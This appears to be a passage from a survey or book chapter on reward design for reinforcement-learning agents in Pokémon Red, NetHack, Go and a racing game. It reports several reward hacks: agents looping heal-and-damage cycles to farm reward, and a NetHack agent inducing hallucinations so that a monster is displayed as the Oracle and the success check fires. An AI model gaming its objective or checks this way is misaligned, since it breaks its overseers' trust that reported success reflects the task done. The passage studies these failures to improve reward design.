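More training reduced the benefit of shaping in Generals.io, where the shaping could not change the best policy. With other rewards, a stronger learner can do worse. Pan and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine faulty rewards in four simulated environments and scored them on the reward the designer intended. More capable agents often earned more of the faulty reward and less of the intended one. In some cases, the agents' behaviour changed suddenly once their networks reached a certain size.

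Pan and colleagues sort the faults into three kinds. A designer may include the right aims but weight them wrongly, as when a traffic-control reward gives too little weight to smooth driving relative to short journeys. A designer may also measure the wrong quantity, as with the points in CoastRunners, or measure the right quantity in only part of the area that matters.

A sudden change is especially a problem for someone who tests a reward on small agents first, because the reward may work well in every test and fail only when a larger agent finds a way to exploit it, like the loop in the corridor.

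OpenAI Five is a partial counterexample, because it shows that a strong learner can get better at winning even when its reward is wrong in some details. The reward was not guaranteed to favour the strategies that win most often. It gave more weight to destroying a barracks than to winning, and for a time a bug heavily penalised heroes for reaching level 25. Yet OpenAI Five kept getting better at winning over ten months. Subtracting the enemy's reward probably helped, because an agent then gained nothing from what its opponent did equally well. Most of the rewarded events, such as destroying towers, also bring a team closer to winning.

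Rewarding an agent for copying human play carries another risk, which grows as the agent approaches and then passes human strength. AlphaGo Zero replaced some of the human corner sequences in Go, known as joseki, with its own. In the interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, David Silver says human players now study the program's sequences and use them in top-level games.

Suppose a designer had added a reward of 0.05 for playing a human joseki, on top of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A new sequence that raised the chance of winning from 50 to 52 percent would add 0.04 to the expected result but lose the 0.05 bonus. The program would then maximize its reward by playing the weaker human sequence, and more training would not change that. The same reward might have helped the program learn good corner play sooner.

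The designer could avoid this by removing the reward once the program reliably played the human sequences, or by basing it on a potential function, which would cancel the 0.05 before the game ended. AlphaStar's designers did neither with their penalty for departing from human play.

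## Pokémon Red: story milestones and the rewards that support them

Pokémon Red, a 1996 role-playing game for Nintendo's Game Boy, takes a new player about 25 hours, far longer than a match of Dota 2. In *Beating Pokemon Red with RL and <10M Parameters* (2025), an online discussion of an agent trained on the game, one contributor reports that billions of random button presses never got the player out of the first town. Another says random play can get halfway along the first road but never reaches the forest beyond it. An untrained agent would therefore learn nothing from a reward given only for finishing the game. Designers have instead rewarded progress through the story and the habits they think support it. Changing just one of these rewards can determine whether an agent makes any progress.

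### The order of the story

The player explores towns, roads and caves with a party of up to six Pokémon, creatures that fight on the player's behalf. Winning battles raises their levels, which makes them stronger. A Pokémon that loses all its health faints. Pokémon Centers restore health. If the whole party faints, the player reappears at the last Center they visited, or at home if they have never visited one. To finish the game, the player must beat eight gym leaders, who act as bosses, and then a final series of opponents that ends with the Champion.

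*The Environment*, a page by Rubinstein and colleagues (2025) about their own agent, charts how the tasks depend on one another. The first tasks have a fixed order. The player chooses a first Pokémon, fetches a parcel from the next town and brings it back, beats the gym leader Brock, and crosses a cave called Mt. Moon to reach Cerulean City. There the player can either fight Misty, the second gym leader, or help a man called Bill, whose ticket leads to a ship and the move Cut. Cut removes small trees, one of which blocks the third gym. After that the player can take on several gyms in different orders, although the quests against a criminal gang follow a fixed sequence, as *Team Rocket* explains.

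Many of these sub-goals are unavoidable, like the first key in Montezuma's Revenge. But thousands of button presses can separate one from the next, so the designer needs a way to guide the agent between them.

### Flowers and waves

Peter Whidden, whose 2023 video of a Pokémon agent drew more than 7.5 million views, first tried a reward for new screens. Like the Random Network Distillation bonus in Montezuma's Revenge, it didn't require him to name any sub-goals. In an account he gave to Dharna and colleagues, he describes a program that stored shrunken copies of the screens the agent had seen. At each step the rule was roughly

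F = b if the new screen differs from every stored screen by more than a threshold, and 0 otherwise.

The program then added the new screen to its collection.

The agent quickly learned to leave the starting room and go outside, but then it stayed in one part of the first town. The water, flowers and people there were animated, and their changing combinations kept producing screens that counted as new, so the agent could earn reward more easily by standing there than by walking to the next town. Whidden raised the threshold for counting a screen as new until the animations no longer met it, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

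He had assumed that a new image meant a new place. The higher threshold worked because waves and flowers change the screen less than a new place does, but too high a threshold could make two similar stretches of road count as one place. Dharna and colleagues point out that an agent that registered only whether flowers were present, not exactly how they looked, would have avoided this problem. It might still have found another endless source of novelty.

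### Four rewards

*Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025) based its exploration reward on map coordinates instead of screens. Unlike the screen image, coordinates don't change when a flower moves. The group, which included Whidden, trained agents with PPO on the story up to the end of Cerulean City, about 20 percent of the game, and rewarded four things.

| What earns reward | Amount |
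|---|---|
| Completing an event, such as an important battle or a step in a quest | 2 |
| Visiting a map square for the first time in the episode | 0.005 |
| Regaining health | 2.5 × the fraction of its full health that each Pokémon regains |
| Gaining levels | 0.5 per level up to a party total of 22, then 0.125 |

If L is the sum of the levels of all the Pokémon in the party, the level reward is

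0.5 × min(L, 22 + (L − 22)/4).

A party with 22 levels earns 11 points. A party with 30 levels earns 0.5 × (22 + 2) = 12, instead of the 15 it would earn at the full rate. Pleines and colleagues wanted to encourage early training without making it worthwhile to fight weak wild Pokémon forever. They chose 22 as a reasonable level for facing Misty.

But L is a total, so two Pokémon at level 11 count as much as one at level 22, although each is much weaker. The agent can also raise L by catching another Pokémon. Agents trained with the level reward ended up with 3.5 Pokémon on average, compared with 1.6 for agents trained without it, but their strongest Pokémon was at about level 27 in both cases. The reward apparently led agents to collect Pokémon more than to train them.

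The other reward amounts also imply a plan for the game. Completing an event earns as much as visiting 400 new squares. Restoring one Pokémon from almost no health to full health earns nearly 2.5 points, more than the 2 points for beating a gym leader.

Pleines and colleagues skipped the choice of a first Pokémon and the parcel errand because both involve backtracking, and a reward for new squares does not help with that. They gave the agent Squirtle, a water Pokémon with an advantage over Brock's rock Pokémon. The agent observed a shrunken image of the screen, its party's health and levels, a list of completed events, and a map of the nearby squares it had already visited. The map showed which squares would still earn reward.

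### Removing and enlarging rewards

Pleines and colleagues trained each version five times and measured progress by seven milestones. The first was reaching Viridian Forest, which comes before Brock's city, and the last was beating a thief in Cerulean City. They also recorded 30 playthroughs by skilled human players.

| Version | Milestones out of 7 | Beat Brock | Reached Cerulean City | Beat Misty | Squares visited |
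|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human players | 7.00 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1,997 |
| All four rewards | 4.19 | 99% | 85% | 27% | 4,275 |
| No level reward | 4.60 | 95% | 79% | 31% | 4,560 |
| No healing reward | 3.94 | 99% | 91% | 7% | 5,637 |
| Ten times the navigation reward | 1.04 | 4% | 0% | 0% | 3,284 |
| No navigation reward | 0.00 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35 |

Without the navigation reward, the agent visited 35 squares on average and reached no milestone. The event reward remained, but the agent never got far enough to earn much of it.

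When the exploration reward was ten times larger, a new square was worth 0.05, and 40 new squares were worth as much as an event. The agent then did little except explore, avoiding battles and menus because they used up steps it could spend walking. Yet it visited fewer squares than the agent with the ordinary reward. The player must beat Brock to reach most of the map, so an agent that rarely beats him soon runs out of new squares. Each event also adds 2,048 steps to an episode that starts with 10,240. The agent with the ordinary reward completed about 35 more events, which would have given it about 72,000 more steps to explore.

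The larger reward therefore failed even as a way to encourage exploration. An agent that planned far enough ahead would have fought Brock to reach the squares beyond his gym. But with Pleines and colleagues' discount factor of 0.997, a reward 3,000 steps away keeps only about 0.01 percent of its value, so the nearby squares were worth far more than all those beyond the gym.

The version without the level reward reached the most milestones, but its lead of 0.4 is smaller than the spread between its five runs, so the lead may be due to chance. Pleines and colleagues suggest that removing the reward freed the agent to concentrate on events. Many events are battles, which raise levels anyway, and that would explain why the strongest Pokémon was no weaker without the reward.

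### Battles that never end

The healing reward gives agents credit for regaining health but doesn't penalize them for losing it. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle-riding agent had a similar reward for moving toward its goal, with no penalty for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles. Agents in Pokémon Red found a similar loop, losing health and regaining it to collect more reward.

Agents that started with Bulbasaur instead of Squirtle most reliably found a way to keep collecting the reward for healing. Bulbasaur can learn Leech Seed, a move that restores its own health during a fight, and the wild Zubats in Mt. Moon restore theirs with Leech Life. With both sides healing, a battle could go on almost indefinitely, and the agent earned a reward each time Bulbasaur regained health. When Bulbasaur was close to fainting, the agent took it to a Pokémon Center for a further reward, then could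 start again. These agents got past Brock to Mt. Moon in 94 percent of episodes but never reached Cerulean City. They healed 399 times per episode on average, compared with 13 for agents that started with Squirtle.

Without the healing reward, agents with Bulbasaur completed about six more events per episode, worth roughly 12.5 points. Divided among 399 heals, that is about 0.03 points per heal. Ignoring discounting, the healing loop therefore made up for the missed events if the average heal restored little more than 1 percent of Bulbasaur's health.

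In at least one run in five, agents that started with Charmander used a different loop, fighting wild Pokémon near home and going back to the player's mother, who heals the party. The same was true of agents that could choose their first Pokémon and agents whose network had a memory. Agents with Squirtle usually avoided such loops. If Pleines and colleagues had tested only Squirtle, the Pokémon they had chosen for the agent, the reward would have looked sound. Booth and colleagues' experiment also showed this risk.

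The next table compares agents trained with and without the healing reward. The fast version of the game shows text faster and leaves out battle animations.

| Starting condition | Beat Brock: with healing reward | Beat Brock: without | Reached Cerulean City: with healing reward | Reached Cerulean City: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squirtle | 99% | 99% | 85% | 91% |
| Squirtle, fast version | 98% | 97% | 93% | 73% |
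| Charmander | 69% | 94% | 53% | 88% |
| Bulbasaur | 95% | 97% | 0% | 26% |
| Agent chooses | 79% | 97% | 75% | 45% |

Pleines and colleagues conclude that removing the healing reward generally made agents worse. That holds for the later milestones, where agents with Squirtle beat Misty in 27 percent of episodes with the reward and 7 percent without it. Agents without the reward almost never visited a Pokémon Center, so whenever the whole party fainted, they reappeared at home and had to walk back. The reward also helped by moving the point where the player restarts, although its formula doesn't include this. A one-time reward for visiting each new Center would have encouraged that directly.

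Subtracting reward for lost health at the same rate as regained health adds it, as OpenAI Five's health reward did, would remove the loop, but Pleines and colleagues did not test this.

### A starter chosen by walking distance

In one version, the agent began at the start of the game and chose its own first Pokémon. It consistently picked Charmander, although Squirtle is the best choice against Brock. The three Pokémon are in a row, and Squirtle takes one more button press to reach than Charmander, while Bulbasaur takes two more. The agent earns reward as soon as it picks one, so the nearest is the best choice in the short run.

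Discounting explains why so small a difference was decisive. Choosing a Pokémon counts as an event worth 2 points, and a delay of one step reduces that by 0.3 percent, or 0.006 points. Beating Brock also earns 2 points, but takes at least 3,000 steps. At the moment of choice those points are worth

2 × 0.997³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00024.

When the agent chooses a Pokémon, one wasted step loses it about 25 times as much reward as beating Brock is worth at that moment. The agent also learned from 2,048-step stretches of play, which were too short to include both the choice and the battle. Pleines and colleagues suggest a hierarchy in which choosing a Pokémon is a single high-level action, so that a few extra steps would no longer determine the choice. They did not build one, and such actions are difficult for an agent to learn from scratch.

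### As many events as a person

Human players completed about 50 events on average and agents with all four rewards completed about 52, but the agents got only a little over halfway through the milestones. The event reward gives 2 points both for taking an optional potion from a passer-by and for earning a gym badge, so it doesn't distinguish story progress from optional tasks. Agents often left Cerulean City without beating Misty.

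Agents and people took about the same number of steps to beat Brock, roughly 5,500. People reached Cerulean City after about 11,200 total steps, while agents needed 25,300. The agents' parties fainted nine times per episode, and people's about twice. The comparison is partly unfair to the agents, because they could not observe which species or moves they had, and the people were skilled players. The agents also kept exploring until their steps ran out, which probably partly explains why they visited more squares than people did.

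Agents often failed Bill's quest, although it takes only three simple interactions. These must happen in the right order, and leaving the house too early resets them. In the fast version, 71 percent of agents visited the house but only 19 percent completed the quest. Agents with a memory completed it in 48 percent of episodes, almost as often as they reached Cerulean City. Memory had a larger effect on this quest than any change to the rewards that Pleines and colleagues tried.

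None of the agents reached the third gym. To cut down the tree in front of it, an agent has to obtain the move Cut, have a Pokémon that can learn it, teach it through the menus and use it there. Nothing earlier in the game requires these steps, and the agent has no reason to try them together. Pleines and colleagues think another reward would be needed, but warn that each added reward creates new opportunities for exploits.

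### To the end of the game, with help

Rubinstein and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the 2025 paper, got an agent past the tree. Their *Results* page describes an agent that beats the whole game "with a few caveats". The caveats concern scripts that perform actions for the agent.

According to *The Environment*, the remaining scripts gave the player unlimited money, discarded ordinary items when the bag was full, and solved the boulder-pushing puzzles. They also taught and used the move Surf, played a flute that wakes a Pokémon blocking the road, and blocked the exit from the final area. Earlier versions also had scripts that taught and used Cut, raised every Pokémon's strength to the maximum, and turned off wild battles. Rubinstein and colleagues later removed these earlier scripts, which had therefore served as a kind of curriculum. They report winning runs with each script removed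 separately, but no stable run with all of them off. They also describe learning the boulder puzzles as future work, so their claim about removing scripts separately may not cover every script.

They chose the starting point to suit the rest of the route. Like Pleines and colleagues, they began after the parcel errand, but they gave the agent Bulbasaur or Charmander because both can learn Cut. Squirtle is the better choice if the plan ends soon after Brock, but a worse one if the agent must later cut down the tree blocking its way. They also made sure the agent received Lapras, which can learn Surf and Strength.

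The agent was not especially good at fighting. About half the game's objectives involve battles, but Rubinstein and colleagues say in *Pokémon Battling* that they did not design a policy for them. An agent that keeps gaining levels and can retry without limit will almost always win eventually. A contributor to the online discussion says the agent pressed buttons more or less at random and picked attacks that do damage.

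Exploration caused more trouble. Even with a reward for visiting new squares, agents didn't spend enough time in the criminal gang's hideout, where they had to complete several tasks. They wandered off to collect reward elsewhere, or fought wild Pokémon in a tower in another town. The designers therefore added extra reward for important areas, which they call map ID rewards. In *Results* they call these their least favourite addition, but they don't know how to do without them unless the agent can read the game's text, since a person learns where to go next by talking to the characters. A critic in the discussion objected that such rewards build knowledge of the game into the agent, and the designers largely accept this.

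Pleines and colleagues rewarded each new square once per episode. Rubinstein and colleagues made an episode last for the whole game but periodically cleared the record of squares visited, so that revisiting a square could earn the reward again. This helps when the story sends the player back to a familiar town, but it also lets an agent collect the same reward once after every reset.

The last important aid was a technique the designers call swarming, which *Results* credits with much of the stability of training. Many copies of the agent play at once. *The Swarm* explains that whenever one copy completes a required objective, all the others load its saved game and continue from there. The idea came from Go-Explore. Before swarming, the copies were scattered across the game, and their experience varied too much for the policy to improve.

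Pleines and colleagues had the opposite worry, that copies restarting together would produce overly similar experience and the agent would forget what it had learned elsewhere, so they let episodes vary in length. Both groups may have been right about their own task, since the first fifth of the game contains far less variety than the whole.

Swarming also makes completing the game easier than it would be for one agent playing from start to finish, because only one copy has to get past each obstacle, perhaps by luck, and the rest then continue from that point. Rubinstein and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may not generalize, and they restart the game after each win to reduce the problem.

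### Penalties for going in circles

*PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026) covers the opening minutes of the game, which the other two groups had skipped. It divides them into leaving the house, walking to the tall grass outside town and winning the first battle against the player's rival, and each task has its own starting point. Early agents paced between two squares, pressed the A button repeatedly or opened menus, and one learned to save the game.

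The designers responded by penalizing repetition. An agent loses a little reward when it visits a square more than three times, and more after five visits. The program also checks the last 20 actions for repeated patterns. The agent loses 0.1 for pressing the same button more than three times in a row, and a further 0.2 after five. Larger penalties had made training collapse because returns became strongly negative. Mudireddy and Patibandla also removed the Start and Select buttons.

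An episode counted as a loop if the agent visited one square more than ten times or the program detected repeated patterns more than 20 times. The share of such episodes fell from 41.2 to 4.7 percent. The agents learned to avoid what the designers penalized, but it is unclear whether they also played better, because the paper gives no success rates for agents trained without the penalties. Agents trained with the penalties left the house in about 65 percent of episodes, reached the grass in 60 percent and won the battle in about half.

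The rewards may let an agent collect points by moving back and forth between two maps. An agent earns 10 points for moving to a new map and another 5 for entering a map for the first time in an episode. If the 10 points are available on every change of map, as the separate reward for a first visit suggests, an agent can gain far more by running up and down the stairs than it loses to the small penalties. Leaving the house ends the episode, so the agent would have a reason to stay inside. Either the program prevented this or most agents didn't discover it.

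Pressing the same button repeatedly is also sometimes the right way to play. Pleines and colleagues found that even a short conversation takes at least ten steps, most of them button presses to advance the text. Mudireddy and Patibandla report that a person sometimes had to step in during conversations when they tested their agents, possibly in part because of the penalty for repeated presses. Removing the Start button does no harm in the first three tasks, but the player needs it to open the menu and use Cut, so an agent without it could not get past the tree at the third gym.

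## NetHack: game score, expert-written programs and rewards from a language model

The Pokémon Red agents could share progress through saved games because the game's map is always the same. NetHack, first released in 1987, generates a new dungeon for every game, so a route that worked in one game is no use in the next. The player controls one of 13 kinds of character, such as a Valkyrie, a wizard or a tourist. The character must descend through about 50 levels to find the Amulet of Yendor, then carry it back to the top and escape, which players call ascending. *diff History for Neural Language Agents* (2023) lists some of the difficulties: monsters get stronger with depth, unvisited areas are hidden, and chance affects the results of many actions. If the character dies, the player has to start again.

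An agent rewarded only for ascending would learn nothing, because a beginner never ascends. A winning game also takes hundreds of thousands of steps, and with a discount factor of 0.999, a win 100,000 steps away is worth less than 10⁻⁴³ of its full value.

A program called BotHack won an older version of the game, the first to do so according to *LuckyMera* (2023), mostly by using an exploit. According to *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which introduced the software researchers use to train agents on the game, BotHack made large numbers of monsters called black puddings appear and killed them, which raised its level and produced useful items. Collecting the same reward repeatedly kept the agent in the corridor from finishing, but BotHack's loop made its character strong enough for the late fights. The game's developers have since removed the exploit.

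### A contest decided by the median score

Researchers usually replace ascension with the game's own score, which rises when the character kills monsters, collects gold or reaches a new level. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports on a contest that used this measure. The contest was open to learning agents and hand-written programs, and received 631 submissions. The organisers ranked entries by number of ascensions, then by median score and then by mean score. No entry ascended, so the median decided the ranking.

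Score is only a rough guide to progress. Games that people win average 6.98 million points, but a player can win with as few as 12,200, and some experts try to win with the lowest score possible. About one in 20 of the winning program's Valkyries scored more than 30,000, although the program never came close to winning the game.

Using the median created another problem, because it gave teams more reason to help their weak characters survive than to get their strong ones deeper into the dungeon. If five games score 1,000, 2,000, 5,000, 9,000 and 40,000, doubling the best score leaves the median at 5,000, but raising the second-lowest score to 6,000 raises the median to 6,000.

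Some entries ended a game once it had passed a certain score, which saved time for other games. Others stayed on the top levels, where the monsters are weaker. Hambro and colleagues describe this as intentional, so it doesn't show that agents trained on score naturally stay there. In both cases the designers were exploiting the measure. Many characters that stayed near the top starved, because a character that doesn't explore can run out of food.

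AutoAscend, a hand-written program, won with a median score of 5,300, nearly three times that of RAPH, the best entry in the neural-network category. Its highest score in a single game was about five times RAPH's highest. Hand-written programs also took second and third place overall. Even RAPH used its network only to choose moves when a monster was close, and hand-written rules chose them the rest of the time.

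Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023), in *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, put the gap in median score at more than fourfold, possibly because they excluded hybrids such as RAPH. The hand-written programs were well ahead by either measure, but 5,300 is only a little better than a beginner's score.

### AutoAscend's plan

AutoAscend's plan has two main stages. According to *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024), the character stays on the first dungeon level until it reaches experience level 8, then descends quickly. It gains experience mainly by killing monsters, so the first stage builds strength where the monsters are weakest.

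Within these stages, the program chooses among 11 strategies. The documentation for *AutoAscend* defines a strategy as a condition for starting and a behaviour to carry out. A more urgent strategy can interrupt the one in progress. If a monster appears during exploration, the program switches to fighting, and if the character's health gets too low, it switches to emergency healing.

The fighting strategy scores 34 possible actions and takes the one with the highest score. Thirty-two of them are moving, hitting, shooting or using a wand in one of eight directions. The other two are waiting and writing "Elbereth" on the floor, a word that frightens many monsters. The program's designers calculated damage from the game's code and a wiki written by players.

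Some strategies prepare the character for later. The program can solve Sokoban, a set of boulder-pushing puzzles, to gain experience. It can use altars to find out which items are cursed, or dip a long sword into a fountain to obtain Excalibur, a powerful weapon. Sokoban is its least common strategy because few characters get far enough to try it.

Under the plan for food, the character eats fresh, safe corpses until it is full. If there are none and it is hungry, it eats its stored rations. As a last resort it prays, but only when it is fainting from hunger and at least 500 turns have passed since its last prayer. In the contest the character fainted at some point in 93 percent of games, and about a third of games ended while it was fainting. Waiting to pray until the character faints may therefore be too risky, and the long first stage probably makes food shortages more likely.

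Unlike the designers of the Pokémon agents, AutoAscend's designers never had to turn their plan into a reward. An agent rewarded for experience levels might stay on the first dungeon level to gain more of them, but AutoAscend leaves when it reaches experience level 8. However, it can't learn from playing whether experience level 6 or 10 would be a better time to leave. In Piterbarg and colleagues' tests, its characters reached dungeon level 3.1 on average, so most games ended early in the second stage or before it.

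### Learning from labelled strategies

Piterbarg and colleagues tested whether a network could learn more from AutoAscend's games if the data also showed which strategy the program was using. They changed the program to record its strategy at every step, then collected a dataset, HiHack, of about 110,000 games containing 3.2 billion steps.

The network trained without strategy labels predicts AutoAscend's next action directly from the screen. The network trained with them first predicts AutoAscend's current strategy, then uses that prediction to select one of 13 smaller networks, which chooses the action. Eleven of these smaller networks correspond to AutoAscend's strategies, one to its opening routine, and one to steps with missing labels.

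Piterbarg and colleagues used an LSTM, which carries a summary of the game from one step to the next. They also used a second kind of network that adds a transformer, which compares recent steps directly. Some networks only imitated AutoAscend, while others also used reinforcement learning. Each trained for 48 hours on one processor, with six random seeds.

| Network and training | Average score without labels | Average score with labels | Average dungeon level without labels | Average dungeon level with labels |
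|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, imitation | 658 | 931 | 1.11 | 1.09 |
| Transformer and LSTM, imitation | 1,318 | 1,151 | 1.36 | 1.26 |
| LSTM, imitation and reinforcement learning | 1,204 | 1,551 | 1.07 | 1.09 |
| Transformer and LSTM, imitation and reinforcement learning | 1,326 | 1,346 | 1.25 | 1.32 |

The labels raised the LSTM's score by about 40 percent with imitation alone and 29 percent with reinforcement learning. Enlarging part of the LSTM without adding labels did not help, so the 40 percent gain did not come just from a bigger network. But AutoAscend averaged 8,556 in the same tests, and the labels closed less than 5 percent of the gap between the LSTM and AutoAscend in either case.

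With imitation alone, the labels lowered the transformer's score. Piterbarg and colleagues found that the LSTM was too weak to fit the data well, whereas the transformer overfitted the training games and played worse in new ones. They conclude that a hierarchy can help a network that underfits and harm one that overfits.

Labels also helped the LSTM's characters survive about 30 percent longer, but did not help them get deeper into the dungeon. AutoAscend's plan may be part of the reason. An agent that copies its rule of staying on the first dungeon level until experience level 8, but fights too badly to reach level 8, will never leave the first dungeon level. The labels also record which strategy AutoAscend chose, but not all the information it had when choosing. The program stores the layout of earlier levels and what it has deduced about its items, while the network has to infer these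 from the screens it has seen.

More data of the same kind would probably not have been enough to match AutoAscend. Piterbarg and colleagues trained networks on datasets of 10 to 100,000 games and found that the gains shrank as the average score approached about 1,000. At the end of 2023, *diff History for Neural Language Agents* still ranked AutoAscend above every other program that played NetHack.

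### Skills with their own rewards

A designer can also give an agent a reward for each skill and let it learn when to use each one. In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025) trained agents this way for 30 billion steps of NetHack, over nine times as many as in HiHack. A controller learns from the task's reward which skill to use and for how long. In most of their experiments, each skill learns from its own reward, which people defined in advance.

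The controller can run a skill for 2, 4, 8 or more steps, in powers of two up to a limit. Its reward is the total task reward earned while the skill runs. Earlier hierarchical agents sometimes learned to switch skills after every step, which made the hierarchy pointless. Here, the controller earns about the same from using a skill once for eight steps as from using it twice for four, so a small bonus for varying its choices discourages it from always choosing the shortest time.

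Skills often stop before they have finished anything useful, so each one also estimates what it would have earned by continuing. If the controller stops skill ω after K more steps, the algorithm estimates the skill's value as

V_ω(sₜ) ≈ r_ω,ₜ + γr_ω,ₜ₊₁ + … + γᴷr_ω,ₜ₊ₖ + γᴷ⁺¹V̂_ω(sₜ₊ₖ₊₁),

where r_ω is the skill's own reward and V̂_ω is its current estimate of future reward. The estimate ignores whatever the other skills do next. This makes learning steadier, because a skill's target doesn't change whenever the controller or another skill changes.

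It also brings back MAXQ's two-door problem. For example, a skill that earns reward for going downstairs earns nothing for arriving in good health, even though the agent may have to fight when the next skill takes over.

Henaff and colleagues report that their agents significantly outperformed agents without a hierarchy on NetHack and kept improving with more training. Their training also ran about 35 times faster than existing hierarchical methods, which had usually learned from only millions of steps. The result shows that a hierarchy can still help after billions of steps, but not how close trained agents are to winning the game. If the other agents trained on the task reward alone, some of the gain may have come from the extra rewards for skills.

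The algorithm can also use automatically generated rewards. This would save people from writing a reward for each skill, but the designers would still need to know what assumptions about good play are built into them.

### A reward from pairs of messages

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to judge which events in NetHack were good, but not to choose actions. The model had learned from a great deal of text written by people, possibly including players' advice about the game. It compared the short messages that appear on about 10 to 20 percent of NetHack's screens, such as a report that the character killed a monster or bumped into a wall.

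The method has four steps:

1. Collect screens from games played by agents at different stages of training. Klissarov and colleagues used agents trained on the game's score.
2. Show the language model two messages at a time. It summarises what it knows about NetHack, analyses both messages, and chooses the better one or neither. The model was the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.
3. Train a small network to give each message a number that predicts these choices.
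4. Train a new agent with PPO, using those numbers as a reward, either alone or together with the game's own reward.

If r(a) and r(b) are the numbers for two messages, the network predicts that the language model will prefer a with probability

P(a over b) = eʳ⁽ᵃ⁾ / (eʳ⁽ᵃ⁾ + eʳ⁽ᵇ⁾).

For example, if killing a monster is assigned the number 2 and bumping into a wall is assigned 0, the probability of preferring the kill is e²/(e² + 1), or about 88 percent. When the model prefers neither, training pushes the two numbers closer together.

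An agent could exploit these numbers by triggering the same good message over and over. To discourage this, the reward for message m is

r(m)/Nᵝ if r(m) is at least ε, and 0 otherwise,

where N is how many times the message has appeared in the current game. The threshold ε removes messages with low numbers, which are more likely to reflect mistakes by the language model. With β = 2, the second appearance earns a quarter of the first reward and the third earns a ninth. Even endless repetition would earn only about 1.64 times the first reward. With β = 1 there would be no such limit, so the choice of exponent matters. Each message has its own count, however, so the agent could still earn more by finding several ways to trigger similar messages.

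An agent trained on Motif's reward alone achieved a higher game score than one trained on the score itself, and combining the two did better still. The agent trained only on score hurried down into the dungeon for gold and the reward for each new level, and met monsters it was too weak to fight. The one trained on Motif's reward killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. This careful play was a better way to raise the score, but the agent trained only on score failed to find it. AutoAscend's first stage follows much the same strategy.

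Motif also helped with rarer rewards. In two tasks, the agent earned a reward of 50 only when it reached dungeon level 3 or 4. Agents trained on that reward alone never succeeded, and adding the novelty bonus from Random Network Distillation didn't help. Motif made significant progress even without the task reward. But when the goal was level 2, the novelty bonus eventually did better than Motif.

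The language model's choices probably reflect what people have written about NetHack and games in general. This is likely to help agents that play at a beginner's level more than it limits them. But the method adds assumptions that a human player wouldn't need. The reward depends only on the message, not on the character's state, even though a meal can save a starving character and choke a full one. The messages also came from agents trained on score, so the comparisons leave out events those agents never reached.

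### Mistaking a monster for the Oracle

Klissarov and colleagues found that combining Motif's reward with a task reward could cause a new kind of failure, which they call misalignment by composition. An agent trained on Motif's reward alone usually played sensibly, but one trained on both could earn the task reward without doing the task. In an example from Dharna and colleagues, the agent sought drug-induced hallucinations in the game, which made it appear to succeed.

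The task was to find the Oracle, a character who lives deeper than dungeon level 5, for a reward of 50. The program counted the task as complete when the Oracle's symbol appeared next to the agent. But while the agent's character is hallucinating, NetHack displays monsters as other creatures chosen at random. The agent could eat something that caused hallucinations, stay near an ordinary monster, and earn the reward if that monster appeared as the Oracle.

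Motif's reward probably made this exploit possible by training the agent to survive. An agent trained only on the rare task reward was unlikely to discover it. Once an agent survived long enough to hallucinate near a monster by accident, the reward of 50 would have encouraged it to do so again.

The people who wrote the test for success wrongly assumed that the Oracle's symbol proved the Oracle was there, much as Whidden had assumed that a new image in Pokémon Red meant a new place. In NetHack, the program could have checked the monster's true identity or the character's depth in the dungeon. Klissarov and colleagues report success in about 30 percent of games with the combined reward, but in some of those games the agent may never have met the real Oracle.

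### A language model and an expert adjust the same reward

A language model can also adjust a reward that people have already designed. Afonso, Leite and colleagues (2025), in *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games*, compared a model with a human expert in a racing game. Both had to choose weights for a reward of the form

rₜ = w₁f₁(sₜ, aₜ) + w₂f₂(sₜ, aₜ) + … ,

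where each f measures something about the driving and each w sets its importance. The measures included speed, leaving the road, position across the road, and how closely the car followed a planned path. The aim was to complete a lap as fast as possible without leaving the track.

After each agent had trained, the expert or OpenAI's o3 model received the previous weights and a text summary of the agent's results, then suggested new weights. Neither saw the car drive. Afonso and colleagues tested the first reward and five revisions from each, with 250 test drives per reward.

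| Reward | Successful laps, language model | Successful laps, expert |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 12.4% | 0% |
| Revision 1 | 73.6% | 13.6% |
| Revision 2 | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| Revision 3 | 72.4% | 86.8% |
| Revision 4 | 76.8% | 93.6% |
| Revision 5 | 80.4% | 26.0% |

The expert reached a higher peak, but the model improved faster at the start and did not collapse at the end. A designer who keeps the best version would prefer the expert's fourth revision, which also had slightly faster laps, while one who automatically uses the latest version would end up with the expert's much worse fifth revision. Saving earlier versions would prevent this and takes few resources compared with training the agents.

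With the expert's first and last rewards, the car failed mostly by running out of time, which happened in 94 percent of test drives with the first and 52 percent with the last. Too large a penalty for leaving the road could cause this, because a car that hardly moves avoids the penalty. The expert also made larger changes to the weights than the model did, which made such a mistake more likely.

This comparison involved only one expert and one model, and a different expert might have stopped after the fourth revision. Afonso and colleagues also caution that the final drop doesn't necessarily mean the expert's reward was flawed. Training with the same reward again could show whether the weights or an unlucky training run caused the drop.

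Most of the human assumptions were already in the measures, and the model's own assumptions affected only how those measures were weighted. If the planned path was a poor racing line, the model could give it less weight but could not replace it with a better one. This limits the damage the model can do, but it also prevents the model from correcting an omission by the people who chose the measures.

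### Writing the sub-tasks first

Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, gave a model much more freedom. Their system, which uses GPT-5, controls simulated robots. It divides a person's instruction into sub-tasks, then writes code that rewards each one. For delivering a package, the sub-tasks were to walk towards it, stand behind it, make contact and push it to the target.

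The system writes several versions of the reward and trains a robot on each. The model uses videos of the robots to score every sub-task from 0 to 1, and explains each score. The system keeps the reward with the highest average score, revises the sub-tasks and code, and repeats the process for five rounds. A model given only the success rate may count a thrown package as a success, but with the videos it can detect the throw and change the reward.

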